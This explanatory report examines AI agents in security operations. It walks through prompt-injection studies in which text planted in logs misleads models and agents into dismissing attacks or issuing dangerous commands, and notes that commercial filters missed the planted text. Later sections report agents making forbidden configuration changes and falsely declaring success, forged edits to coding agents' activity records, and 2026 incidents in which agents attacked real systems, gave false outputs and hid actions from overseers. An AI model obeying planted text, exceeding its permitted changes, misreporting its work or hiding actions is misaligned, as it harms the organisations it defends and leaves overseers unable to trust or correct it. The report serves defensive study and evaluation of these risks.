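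DenyHosts, Fail2ban and BlockHosts searched for familiar phrases anywhere in a log line, including the part written by an outsider. Cid's fix for DenyHosts added one character to one search pattern. Fail2ban and BlockHosts received official patches, but DenyHosts had none when Cid published.

Ormandy, a security researcher, had reported similar attacks a year earlier and warned the developers that more remained. He considered the whole design "fundamentally flawed" because strangers could control what a highly privileged program read. Cid agreed that the technique was not new, but the developers had fixed the earlier holes and his attack used a different log message. Ormandy preferred to enforce strong passwords and ignore the failed guesses. For anyone who insisted on automatic blocking, he recommended reading a separate login record, which stores each detail in its own fixed field.

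### What planted text does to a model's judgement

A programmer can fix a search pattern by specifying exactly where in the line the address must appear. Language models have no equally firm boundary between instructions and outside data, and prompt injection exploits this. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), an industry proposal for securing agents, explains that a model processes both together as one body of text.

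Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured the effect on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They generated 200 artificial log entries for each test, 120 of them malicious, and planted text in one field of each malicious entry. The model classified the entries as benign or malicious, summarised them or recommended a response. It had no tools, so an attack could only make it give a wrong answer. They counted an attack as successful if the model called a malicious entry benign, omitted or played down the malicious activity in a summary, or recommended doing nothing.

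Pandey and Bhujang tried four kinds of planted text. Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never worked in classification and rarely worked elsewhere. Text that looked like encoded data failed in every test. False claims of authority and imitations of trusted formatting were much more effective.

The table gives the average success rate across all four kinds of text, and then the rate for whichever kind worked best on each task.

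| Protection | Average | Best attack on classification | Best attack on summaries | Best attack on recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Log fields labelled as untrusted data | 17.3% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Labels and a keyword filter | 13.2% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Labels and a fixed set of answers | 11.8% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

The averages overstate how well the protections work because they include two kinds of text that almost always failed. An attacker who knew this would use the other two, which together succeeded about 51% of the time without protection and 24% with a fixed set of answers.

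The protection with the lowest average was not the best for every task. False claims of authority misled the classifier more often when it had to choose from fixed answers than when a keyword filter had removed suspicious phrases. The margin of error is seven to nine percentage points, so smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. Pandey and Bhujang did not test the filter and the fixed answers together.

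Summaries were the task most vulnerable to planted text. Writing one involves choosing what matters and how strongly to word it, so the planted text has more choices to influence. The misled summaries were also hard to spot. In the test with the 96% success rate, they usually left the attack out, softened it or concluded that nobody needed to act. Few labelled it benign outright, so a program that checked only for explicit benign labels would have missed nearly all of them.

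The text that looked like encoded data never changed the outcome, which means the model could recognise these attacks when nothing swayed it. The errors in the other tests therefore came from the planted text, not from a general inability to read logs.

But the test used one older model and artificial data, and the attacker could not adjust the text after seeing a result. Evidence about prompt injection also goes out of date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst from earlier published findings. It predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time against an unprotected classifier, but none succeeded against the real model.

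### Agents that can run commands

If an attacker misleads an agent that only summarizes logs, the original entries stay intact, and an analyst who reads them can still find the attack. If the agent also has tools, it may change a system before anyone reads the logs.

Shah tested this in April 2026 with eight models acting as debugging agents, which read logs to find and repair faults in cloud systems. These agents are not security responders, but they work in a similar way. Shah planted commands in 32 log entries and other records, and added ten harmless records for comparison. The agents could read the records and issue commands, but the test system intercepted the commands so that none took effect. Each model saw each record five times under each set of instructions, which made 160 attack trials and 50 harmless ones per model.

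In the first three columns of figures, the instructions allowed the agent to investigate and fix problems. In the last column, they told it to report its findings and not fix anything.

| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command after a harmless record | Issued the planted command when told only to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
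| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

The worst result is not typical, since half of the models issued the planted command in fewer than one in six trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued it, but it issued some other dangerous command in 19.4% of the attack trials and in none of the harmless ones, so the planted text probably still affected it. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often after harmless records as after attacks, so part of its rate after attacks may reflect a general tendency to act. The figures for dangerous commands in general are less certain than those for the planted commands because Shah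 sorted the commands automatically, using a method that had not been validated.

Recognising an attack did not always stop a model from helping the attacker. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed the obviously malicious part of a planted command and issued the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system. Shah reports that Sonnet flagged the planted text in 71.9% of trials but issued a dangerous command in 19.4%. These totals don't show how often it did both in the same trial.

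Microsoft's commercial filter caught one of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none, while Amazon's did not inspect what an agent's tools returned. An open-source filter caught one attack and wrongly flagged a harmless record. Yet the filters detected the same text when Shah presented it outside a log. Shah attributes this to timestamps, service names and error messages making the text look like routine operations. When Shah reported the problem, Google replied that such bypasses were outside the scope of its reward programme.

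Telling the agents only to report was much more effective, except with Llama. But a responder that has to lock accounts can't follow that instruction.

### When the action changes the monitoring

Suppose ten log entries would each reveal an attack, and planted text misleads an agent 33% of the time, the success rate of the best attack on classification against fixed answers. If the agent judges the entries independently, the chance that it dismisses all ten is 0.33^10, or about 1 in 65,000. But if the agent can also edit detection rules, and any one of the entries could persuade it to add an exclusion that covers the attacker's address, the attacker needs only one success. The chance of at least one in ten is 1 − 0.67^10, or about 98%.

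These figures are illustrative. Text that fools a model once will probably fool it again, which would bring the two chances closer together. An agent may also be harder to persuade to edit a rule than to give a wrong verdict. Neither Shah nor Pandey and Bhujang report how often planted text leads an agent to change a detection rule or a log setting. But an exclusion lasts, and it would hide the attacker's later actions, including those that leave no planted text.

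An attacker may be able to cut off the company's logs without getting the agent to change any logging or alerting rules. Planted text could convince the agent that the server forwarding those logs is infected, and isolating the server would look like ordinary containment. Neither the audit log nor the agent's explanation would reliably reveal the deception.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, after using one of the company's AI tools. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Binance*, a Reuters article about the company's initial report, an employee on the team that develops Binance's cryptocurrency wallets downloaded a tool in June that hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but by then the hackers had learned who worked on the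 team.

In September another engineer downloaded malicious code after interviewing for a job at a company that did not exist. On 20 October the hackers used that engineer's computer, together with an internal AI tool, to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used one developer's computer and credentials stolen from the other to start the theft. They moved 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP within four minutes, and were still taking funds nearly four hours after the first transfer. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

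Some coverage gives AI a larger role than its own details support. Constantin's (2026) timeline in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* agrees with Reuters that the hackers used the tool to reach the developers' systems, and that a script run with stolen credentials attacked the exchange's wallets. But the article begins by saying that they used the tool to take control of the wallets. Landymore (2026) explains that the first employee was trying to install an AI coding tool when a malicious advertisement led to a tampered copy of Homebrew, an ordinary program for installing software, but the headline, *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames AI-assisted programming.

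Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the new element was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. He argued that none of the other steps, including the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, needed a model. He said security experts have spent years asking what hackers can do with AI models, but have paid much less attention to what hackers can do with the AI tools companies already run. Segal sells a security product, but his account of the tool's role matches the Reuters timeline.

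Neither Reuters nor Segal says what the tool was for or what permissions it had. It may have been able to run commands on colleagues' computers, or only have found information that helped the hackers reach those computers. The hackers may have planted text for it to read, or typed requests from the engineer's computer. If they typed requests, this was not prompt injection, and a filter for planted text would not have helped. It is also unclear whether the tool needed anyone's approval, or whether its activity on 20 October raised an alert.

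A security responder would be at least as useful as the tool to an intruder who had taken over an analyst's computer, particularly if the responder worked through a SOAR platform that stored credentials for many other tools. Neither account describes the tool as a security responder, so the theft is not an example of a responder disabling its own monitoring.

### How well the defences work

Newer models resist planted text better, but the evidence doesn't show that they are immune. None of the 160 attacks on Sonnet succeeded, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.3%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 90% chance of at least one success, and putting text into a log takes almost no effort. Shah also used a fixed set of attacks, whereas a real attacker can revise the text. Shah cites earlier work by Zhan and colleagues, in which attacks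 adapted to each defence defeated all eight defences tested. However, vendors have released newer models since April 2026, and attacks may succeed less often against them than Shah found.

Separating data from instructions helps, but labels alone are weak because the model can ignore them. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, they cut the average attack success rate by about a third. Some designs go further and use two models. One reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and the other chooses actions without seeing that text. Neelou and colleagues object that such designs are slower and require companies to rebuild their applications, but they are promoting an alternative that includes putting labels around outside text.

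Even two separate models don't fully solve the problem for a SOC, because separating them protects the choice of action better than the judgement behind it. The first model has to pass on some kind of verdict, and if planted text leads it to answer "benign", the second may close the alert without receiving the text.

A SOC could also follow Ormandy's advice and give the responder only fixed fields, such as times, addresses and counts of failed sign-ins. This would work for the password spraying in the clerk's case, which is visible from the counts alone, but not for many attacks on websites, where the evidence is the text the attacker sent.

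Pandey and Bhujang propose requiring a model to cite the specific fields that support any benign verdict. A separate program could then check that those fields exist and reject any that an outsider can write. It would reject a note in a web request claiming that a security manager had approved the activity, but could accept an entry in the company's own register of approved changes. Pandey and Bhujang did not test this. A model might still cite a genuine entry unrelated to the alert, so the program would also have to check that the account, machine and time matched. Tsegai and colleagues built an improved system that required stronger evidence before closing an alert. Their results suggest that such rules can reduce wrong closures, but their test did not include planted text.

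Restricting the agent's tools is the most dependable defence, because it works even if the model treats everything it reads as true. Shah notes that an attacker cannot make an agent that can only read logs change permissions or run an outsider's program. For agents that need to do more, Shah recommends a fixed policy outside the model that allows reading, requires approval for changes, and blocks commands that alter permissions. Shah expects this policy to stop most of the attacks in the study but did not test it.

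For a responder, the same policy could block edits to detection rules, suppressions and log settings. It would also have to cover playbooks, because a read-only agent can still cause harm if its verdict triggers one. Approval is a weaker safeguard if the approver relies on the agent's summary, which was the output that planted text distorted most easily.

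## How often do AI agents act wrongly, and does human approval catch it?

Planted text causes only some of the wrong actions that AI agents take. In a simulation of an intrusion, published in January 2026, agents found the real threat but often also acted against harmless targets. Companies usually rely on a person's approval to catch such mistakes, but this works less well if the person sees the agent's verdict first or has hundreds of requests to check.

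### Wrong containment in a simulated intrusion

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models from late 2025 as security responders. In each episode, an attacker sends a phishing email, uses stolen credentials, moves to another machine, reads data and tries to send it out. A language model plays the attacker within fixed rules and keeps advancing while the agent investigates. The agent has 15 steps to search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate a computer, block a domain, reset a user or file its report.

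Barnes scored each agent on its actions, not on its written report. The containment rate is the share of episodes in which the agent took any containment action. The false positive rate is the share of episodes in which at least one containment action hit the wrong target. The evidence-gated action rate is the share of containment actions that the agent took after checking trusted evidence about the specific target.

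Each model played 40 episodes. The 95% intervals below are rough and treat the episodes as independent.

| Model | Any containment | Wrong containment | 95% interval for wrong containment | Actions after checking trusted evidence | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 68–91% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 50–78% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42–71% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
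| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 31–60% | 39.2% | 10.6 |

All four models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they showed too little restraint, taking roughly four wrong containment actions for every ten correct ones. In the payroll clerk's case, an agent like this would lock the clerk's account and might also isolate a colleague's laptop.

Sonnet 4.5 appears the most careful mainly because it acted less often. It contained nothing in 15 of the 40 episodes, although each involved an attack. When it did act, it hit a wrong target in 18 of 25 episodes (72%), compared with 70% to 83% for the other three models. Sonnet also waited much longer than GPT-5.2 before its first containment but was hardly more likely to have checked trusted evidence about the target.

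The simulator's overall score would have been a poor guide for a buyer. DeepSeek scored highest, GPT-5.2 came second despite its wrong actions, and Sonnet scored lowest. Models earned points for correct containment, but Barnes had capped the penalty for wrong containment.

Every scenario also contained planted text. Barnes counted an injection as successful if the agent used a detail, such as a domain name, that appeared only in that text. Text that resembled ordinary security work succeeded 15% to 25% of the time, depending on the model. Obvious orders succeeded 0% to 7% of the time, and more complex attacks 0% to 10%. The studies of text planted in logs found a similar pattern. These rates are well below the rates of wrong containment, so planted text probably doesn't explain most of the wrong actions.

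The test was limited to one simulator and one kind of attack, it had no human participants for comparison, and newer models have replaced all four it covered. Barnes describes only 20 standard evaluation scenarios but reports 40 standard episodes per model. If the agents met each scenario twice, the true intervals are wider. The instructions also listed every containment tool with examples, which may have encouraged the agents to use them. But Barnes noticed during development that models were less willing to act when the evidence looked unrealistic, so a cruder test might have made them seem more restrained than they are.

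### Newer models and unfinished repairs

Later tests include newer models but measure different mistakes. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) tested 23 models on disk copies from ten compromised cloud servers, along with alerts and scan results from a security product. Each model had to work out what the attacker had done and write a repair plan, which nobody carried out. Three language models graded the results against 280 checkpoints written by security experts. On a sample of 60 checkpoints, their scores agreed closely with a human expert's.

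No model found and fully repaired everything on any server. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, scoring 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for its repair plans. However, its averages cover only nine of the ten tasks because it refused one on safety grounds. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% for detection but only 36.0% for its repair plans.

Most of the planning errors were incomplete fixes rather than wrong actions. An agent would recommend deleting a malicious program but leave out replacing the stolen credentials or checking that the company's own service still worked afterwards. In a SOC, an incomplete fix can be harder to notice than a wrong one because nobody complains about it, and the ticket closes while the attacker still has a way back in.

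The agents also depended heavily on alerts. Only 30% to 40% of the attackers' actions raised an alert, and the agents rarely searched the rest of the disk. On average they scored 75.4% for detecting malicious files, processes and network addresses, but 58.8% for detecting the hidden changes that let an attacker keep access after a restart. An agent that mostly follows alerts will find even less if someone has weakened the alerting.

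Even so, the agents did far better than the conventional scanner Wang and colleagues used for comparison, which scored 2.1% on those hidden changes. Written procedures from an incident-response team also helped, raising GPT-5.4's planning score on one server from 26% to 83%. But they lowered GLM-5.1's detection score by 12 points on another, perhaps because the model stopped searching once it reached the end of the procedures.

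In *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, October 2026), agents made real changes to running business applications. The 20 tasks involved service faults, not attacks, but the models were more recent and included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A repair passed only if the service recovered, the fix survived a restart or a repeat of the fault, and the agent made only changes the task allowed. The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest reasoning setting, passed 64.3% of its trials.

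Of 3,000 trials across ten models, 1,948 failed. In 448 of the failures (23% of failures and 15% of all trials), the agent changed a setting outside the permitted list. Fu and colleagues had detailed records for 439 of these cases. In 261 of them, the agent changed a part of the system other than the faulty one, and in 51 it changed protected settings on the database server.

The rate of forbidden changes varied a lot between models. GPT-6 Astra failed 41% of its trials across all reasoning settings, and about a tenth of those failures involved a forbidden change, or roughly 4% of its trials. Claude Fable 5.1 failed 56%, and a quarter to a third of those failures involved one, or 14% to 19% of its trials. Fu and colleagues did not count changes to logging separately, so these figures don't show how often an agent would alter a log setting.

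In 672 trials, the agent made every change in the reference solution but still failed. About half of these agents declared success before the system had recovered. Most of the others failed a safety check, often because they kept making changes. For example, some raised a connection limit to the right level and then raised it past its maximum. Agents that left the system alone after a complete fix passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that made further changes.

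More reasoning made little difference. Across the eight models with five reasoning settings, the combined pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest. A SOC therefore can't count on a higher setting to make an agent stop at the right moment.

### How people compare

People also isolate the wrong machine, so an agent's error rate is hard to interpret without a human rate for comparison. Fu and colleagues cite a test in which human administrators safely fixed 93.4% of database faults, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system. That gap is large, but it may not carry over to security response.

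Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*. They put a network of 37 virtual machines under automated attack for two hours. Defenders could switch a machine off or block its traffic to the rest of the network, and the score combined harm from the attack with disruption from the defence. The automated defenders were not language models and had learned by trial and error in a simulator.

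Five people with experience of log analysis had the lowest total penalty and handled false positives best. The best learned program came closest to them. A simple program that acted on every alert blocked the attacker effectively but caused a lot of disruption. Blocking a machine's traffic also cut off its alerts, so even a correct block left the defenders with less information.

Five people is a small group, and they worked from the evidence themselves. Someone who approves an agent's request has a different job, because the agent has already suggested an answer.

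### Did analysts told "safe" miss three times as many attacks?

An October 2026 article on the Russian site SecurityLab claims that analysts missed three times as many attacks when an AI had told them "safe" as when they worked without its advice (Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*). The figure probably comes from a Microsoft experiment whose closely matching results Bono (2025) reported a year earlier in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*.

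Bono randomly divided 167 security analysts into three groups and asked each analyst to judge 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. The 52 analysts in the control group worked alone. Another 56 saw the verdict and explanation that Microsoft's phishing agent gave for each email. The remaining 59 received the emails in the agent's order of priority without knowing that an AI was involved. Bono paid analysts more if they were fast and accurate.

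The agent had judged all 93 emails in the original collection correctly, so Bono had to create mistakes. He relabelled some malicious emails as "not malicious" and some harmless ones as malicious, each with a plausible explanation. Each analyst received one planted mistake of each kind.

| What the analysts did | Saw the agent's verdict | Worked alone |
|---|---|---|
| Caught a malicious email that the agent had flagged | 88% | 82% |
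| Missed a malicious email that the agent had called safe | 46% | 17% |
| Cleared a harmless email that the agent had called safe | 86% | 65% |
| Condemned a harmless email that the agent had called malicious | 54% | 48% |

The "three times" figure is the ratio of 46% to 17%, or 2.7, rounded up, and it applies only to malicious emails that the agent had mislabelled. Each queue held five malicious emails, and the agent correctly flagged four of them. From the rates in the table, an analyst would catch about 4.1 of the five, with or without the agent's verdicts. The agent's advice therefore left the total number of missed attacks about the same, but it made analysts more likely to miss the attacks that the agent had missed, which a human check is supposed to catch.

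The analysts' trust was reasonable, because Bono had told them that "not malicious" verdicts were 95% correct, and in each queue 19 out of 20 were. But an analyst who always agreed with the verdicts would never catch an error. The order of the emails may also have contributed, because analysts who saw the verdicts got the mislabelled email after the first five, while the control group got it at a random point.

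Bono concludes that analysts gain little from reading emails that the agent has marked safe, and Microsoft's product closes those emails automatically. The trial's numbers make this conclusion less clear. If analysts read only the flagged emails, they would catch about 3.5 of the five malicious ones, or 70%. Reading the other 20 too would raise this to 81%. Bono set up the queues to match Microsoft's internal measurements, in which the agent found about 80% of malicious emails. A company has to decide whether catching about half of the malicious emails the agent misses justifies reading five times as many emails.

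The trial also shows substantial benefits. The analysts who saw the verdicts correctly cleared far more harmless emails. If they had read only the flagged emails, they would have found at least three times as many malicious ones per minute as the control group. Cloud Security Alliance's *A Benchmark Study of AI Agents in the SOC* (2025) likewise found that analysts using Dropzone AI's product worked 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate. Each study tested a single product, and Bono works for the company that sells the product in his trial.

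### How strong is automation bias?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, and its strength varies widely between experiments. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy with members of the public on an identification task. When the task was easy and the AI's advice was wrong, an estimated 8.3% of cadets and 18.2% of the public followed it.

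*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine earlier studies and none in four others. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did a task from their normal work. Many of the studies that found a strong effect used paid online workers, who judged something they knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

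That pattern should favour SOCs, whose analysts are experts with a stake in the answer. But almost half of Bono's participants missed the mislabelled email, even though they were professional analysts doing a familiar task. One difference is that Bono's agent was usually right. In a SOC with a good agent, analysts see few errors and have little reason to keep looking for them.

### What SOC staff worry about

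For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (August 2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The participants included analysts, engineers, managers and red teamers, who test defences by attacking them. When asked to rate five risks of using language models, almost all gave over-reliance the highest rating.

Participants mostly blamed human habits for this. One manager described how people start to trust a model in everyday life, bring it to work, skip one review because the output has been fine, and then skip more. Others mentioned time pressure, exhaustion and feeling less responsible for a shared decision. A few admitted they didn't always check the output themselves. One engineer noted that a model can produce a persuasive argument for a wrong answer, so explanations may not help much.

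Some participants also thought that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes. First-line analysts are often the least experienced people in a SOC, so they would be the least able to check the agent's requests. Senior analysts could check them instead, but that would take up the time of the people the SOC can least spare.

Most participants wanted a person to verify a model's output before it took effect. One analyst with more than 20 years' experience disagreed, arguing that acting late is riskier than acting on a model's mistake. "If an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal," he said, because an administrator can unlock it the next day. Security chiefs also argued for automation, saying that people cannot possibly handle the number of alerts. One of them, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, had already automated the triage of alerts about sign-ins from two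 distant places within an impossibly short time.

Many participants thought a model should lean towards false positives and leave the final decision to a person. This makes sense for alerts, where a false positive takes a few minutes to read. It is bad advice for an agent that can act by itself, because a false positive then blocks a business partner or isolates a server. GPT-5.2 already leaned towards false positives in Barnes's simulation.

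The interviews record opinions and don't measure error rates. People with an interest in language models were more likely to volunteer, and most participants worked in Western Europe. The researchers themselves put over-reliance on the list of risks, though participants had raised similar concerns earlier in the interviews.

### Three hundred requests a day

Antipov cites a February 2026 survey of 1,450 security specialists by Vectra AI, which sells threat detection. Their organisations received nearly 3,000 alerts a day on average and left 63% of them unhandled. If an agent at such a company asked for approval on one alert in ten, it would make about 300 requests a day. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take 15 hours, or two analysts' full working days.

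Two analysts would still be too few to answer requests promptly. If requests arrived at random over an eight-hour day and review times varied around three minutes, two reviewers in a standard queueing model would be busy 94% of the time, and the average wait before anyone opened a request would eventually reach about 22 minutes. A third reviewer would cut the wait to about a minute, but each reviewer would have nothing to review for more than a third of the day.

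The 15 hours might also provide little protection. If 30 of the 300 requests are wrong and reviewers perform like the analysts in Bono's trial who saw the agent's verdicts, they would approve 54% of the wrong requests, allowing about 16 wrong actions. They would also reject 12% of the 270 correct requests, stopping about 32 justified actions. Judging an email differs from judging a request to isolate a server, so the real figures could be much better or worse. But a company that requires approval should measure both kinds of error.

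A second AI agent could check requests more cheaply than a person could. In Tsegai and colleagues' improved triage system, the agent that judges proposed verdicts corrected 31 wrong ones without reversing any correct ones.

A second agent that checks the first also needs the authority to stop it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a simulated SOC team in which the lead agent contained the wrong server. Another agent identified the right one, explained the evidence and objected. The lead agent told it to note the disagreement in its own record, and the wrong server stayed contained.

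### The case for acting at machine speed

Waiting for approval also gives the attacker time. Attackers take an average of 48 minutes to move beyond the first computer, according to CrowdStrike, and some are much faster. A 22-minute approval queue would use up almost half of that time, not counting the delay in raising the alert. At night there may be nobody to approve anything. The Binance hackers moved a large amount of cryptocurrency within four minutes, which is barely enough time for one review.

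Letting an agent act without review should also be compared with current practice. If the organisations in the Vectra AI survey really leave 63% of their alerts unhandled, the alternative to an imperfect agent is often no response at all.

The analyst who would rather lock the account has a sound argument, and simple arithmetic shows how far it extends. Suppose that waiting for approval adds 40 hours of clean-up work if an attack is real, and that wrongly locking the payroll clerk's account wastes two hours. If *p* is the probability that the attack is real, locking the account at once costs less on average when:

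40*p* > 2(1 − *p*)

This is true whenever *p* is above about 5%. But if wrongly isolating the payroll server would waste 360 hours of work across the company, *p* has to be above 90% to justify isolating it. The same evidence can therefore justify locking the account immediately but waiting for a person to approve isolating the server.

These sums leave out harm that nobody notices, such as the loss of a log feed that depends on the locked account.

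Speed also doesn't guarantee that the responder stops more attacks. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, compared automatic containment with human review in a simulation modelled on Google's published infrastructure:

| | Human review | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, out of 73 | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to containment | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
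| Reviews per day | 76 | 6 |

Automatic containment was about three times as fast as waiting for human approval and needed far less attention, but it stopped about half as many attacks. Two of its 16 daily actions were wrong. The better choice depends on how much damage an attacker can do in the extra 20 minutes that approval takes. Real analysts may be slower than the simulation assumed, especially at the end of a long shift.

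### Which actions justify the wait

A SOC can combine the two approaches by deciding in advance which actions need approval. The most important criteria are whether someone can undo the action, how many people or systems it affects, and whether it weakens monitoring. An agent's confidence is a poor substitute for these criteria, because a confident agent can still be wrong about what a server does.

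| Action | Can the SOC undo a mistake? | Reach | Effect on monitoring | When a person should review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End a user's sessions | Yes, the user signs in again | One person | Usually none | Afterwards, by sampling |
| Lock an ordinary account | Yes, once someone notices | One person | None, unless a log feed or analyst uses it | Soon afterwards |
| Isolate a laptop | Yes, but work stops meanwhile | One person | May cut off some logs | Soon afterwards |
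| Isolate a server | Yes, but the outage has already done harm | Potentially the whole company | May cut off logs from many machines | Before, with exceptions agreed in advance |
| Rebuild a machine | No | One machine and its users | Erases local records | Before |
| Close an alert | Yes, if someone looks again | Possibly a whole attack | Removes it from the queue | Afterwards, by sampling |
| Change a detection rule, suppression or log setting | The setting, but often not the missed alerts or logs | Every later event it covers | Direct | Before, every time |

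The exceptions for servers could include ransomware that is already encrypting files, since waiting could do more harm than almost any outage. The SOC should also treat an account or laptop as a server if other systems depend on it, which requires an accurate list of those dependencies. A company may want two people to approve the most serious actions.

The policy has to run outside the model. In Canale's tests, language models that triaged alerts alone removed 90% of false positives but also discarded 31% to 44% of the attacks they triaged. Canale then added fixed rules that sent the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts and limited which others Gemini 4 could close. In three simulations, the rules sent 80% of the detected attacks to analysts regardless of the model's output, and Gemini 4 discarded none of the 25 attacks it was allowed to assess. The rules reduced the problem but did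 not eliminate it, since Gemini 4 discarded four attacks in three further simulations.

If such a policy cut the 300 daily requests to 30, reviewers could spend ten minutes on each and need only five hours. They could use some of that time to read the original log entries and record their own view before opening the agent's verdict. In Bono's trial, analysts who worked without the verdict caught 83% of the malicious emails that the agent had called safe, while those who saw it caught 54%. The analysts without the verdict also wrongly flagged more harmless emails, so reviewers should see the agent's reasoning after recording their own view but before making a final decision.

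## Have AI agents weakened their own oversight?

An agent that misjudges an attack may isolate the wrong server. If it also alters its own log, or the detection rule that would have raised an alert about the mistake, it makes the mistake harder for the SOC to discover. Whether agents do this in practice depends on whether their permissions let them change their own monitoring, whether the change would help them finish a task, and how often they make the change when both are true.

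Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. At the payroll clerk's company, one agent might have permission to edit every detection rule but never misuse it, while another would readily delete log entries but can't reach the log. A review of permissions would raise concerns about only the first agent, even though the second is less trustworthy.

### Attempts, permissions and impossible tasks

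Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, separates an agent's behaviour from its surroundings with a simple product:

chance of overstepping = *a* × *b*

Here *a* is the chance that the agent attempts something outside its authorised limits at a given step, and *b* is the chance that the environment lets the attempt take effect. An agent that attempts this in 2% of its steps and is never blocked oversteps in 2% of its steps. So does an agent that attempts it in 40% of its steps and is blocked 95% of the time. Their incident counts would look the same, but removing the restrictions would raise the second agent's rate twentyfold. Bouke cautions that *a* depends on what the agent encounters, so it is not a fixed trait.

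Bouke reviewed 22 incidents published between January 2025 and September 2026, and in 20 of them the environment let the agent's action take effect. Selection probably explains part of this, since blocked attempts rarely become published incidents. If agents hide some of their attempts, the recorded rates will also be too low.

Six of the incidents involved tasks that the agent could not complete within its limits. Suppose an agent keeps attempting such a task until it either exceeds its limits or gives up. If the chances of these on each attempt are *e* and *g*, the chance that it eventually exceeds its limits is *e*/(*e* + *g*). With *e* at 1% and *g* at 4%, that is 20%. If *g* falls to 0.25%, it rises to 80%, even though *e* is unchanged. Bouke cites a benchmark in which letting agents abandon impossible tasks cut cheating from 54% to 9%.

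### Activity records that agents can edit

The clearest evidence that AI agents have the opportunity to weaken their own oversight comes from coding agents. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, three widely used agents that work from a developer's command line with that developer's permissions. The paper compares them with operating systems, which normally keep an audit trail that the audited program cannot change. These agents keep their activity records in files that their own tools can modify.

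When Li and colleagues added a forged entry to a saved session and resumed the session, all three agents accepted the entry as a genuine message from the user. A forged entry could therefore look like an instruction or approval that no person gave. A sandbox, which confines a program to a restricted environment, doesn't solve this problem if it contains both the agent and its records.

Editable records were one of many gaps. Li and colleagues judged that agents had a full equivalent for only 11 of 116 protections and functions that operating systems provide, and that 65 were missing. Their experiments covered 25 of the 116 and changed two verdicts, both from missing to partly present.

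Li and colleagues tested whether protections hold, so their results don't show how often anyone gets past them, or that coding agents rewrite their records in ordinary work. An agent's record can also be incomplete without any interference, as the Copilot audit gap showed. A SOC that uses a coding agent for security work should still not treat the agent's local history as an audit log. The coding-agent results don't apply directly to products such as Microsoft's triage agent, whose actions Microsoft records in a separate service.

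### What agents did in the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers and testers disclosed that agents had attacked real systems during security tests. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four intrusions by its Claude models. OpenAI published a technical report on its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. The evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the same incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, described a separate case in its *Incident Report*.

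| Incident | Did agents alter their own records or monitoring? | Did agents try to hide their actions from people? |
|---|---|---|
| Four intrusions by Claude models | None found | None found |
| Hugging Face intrusion by OpenAI's agents | Yes, with false outputs in about 7% of the transcripts examined, but no successful edits to earlier entries found | Rarely |
| UK test of seven models | No attack on AISI's systems found | Yes, in the most serious case |

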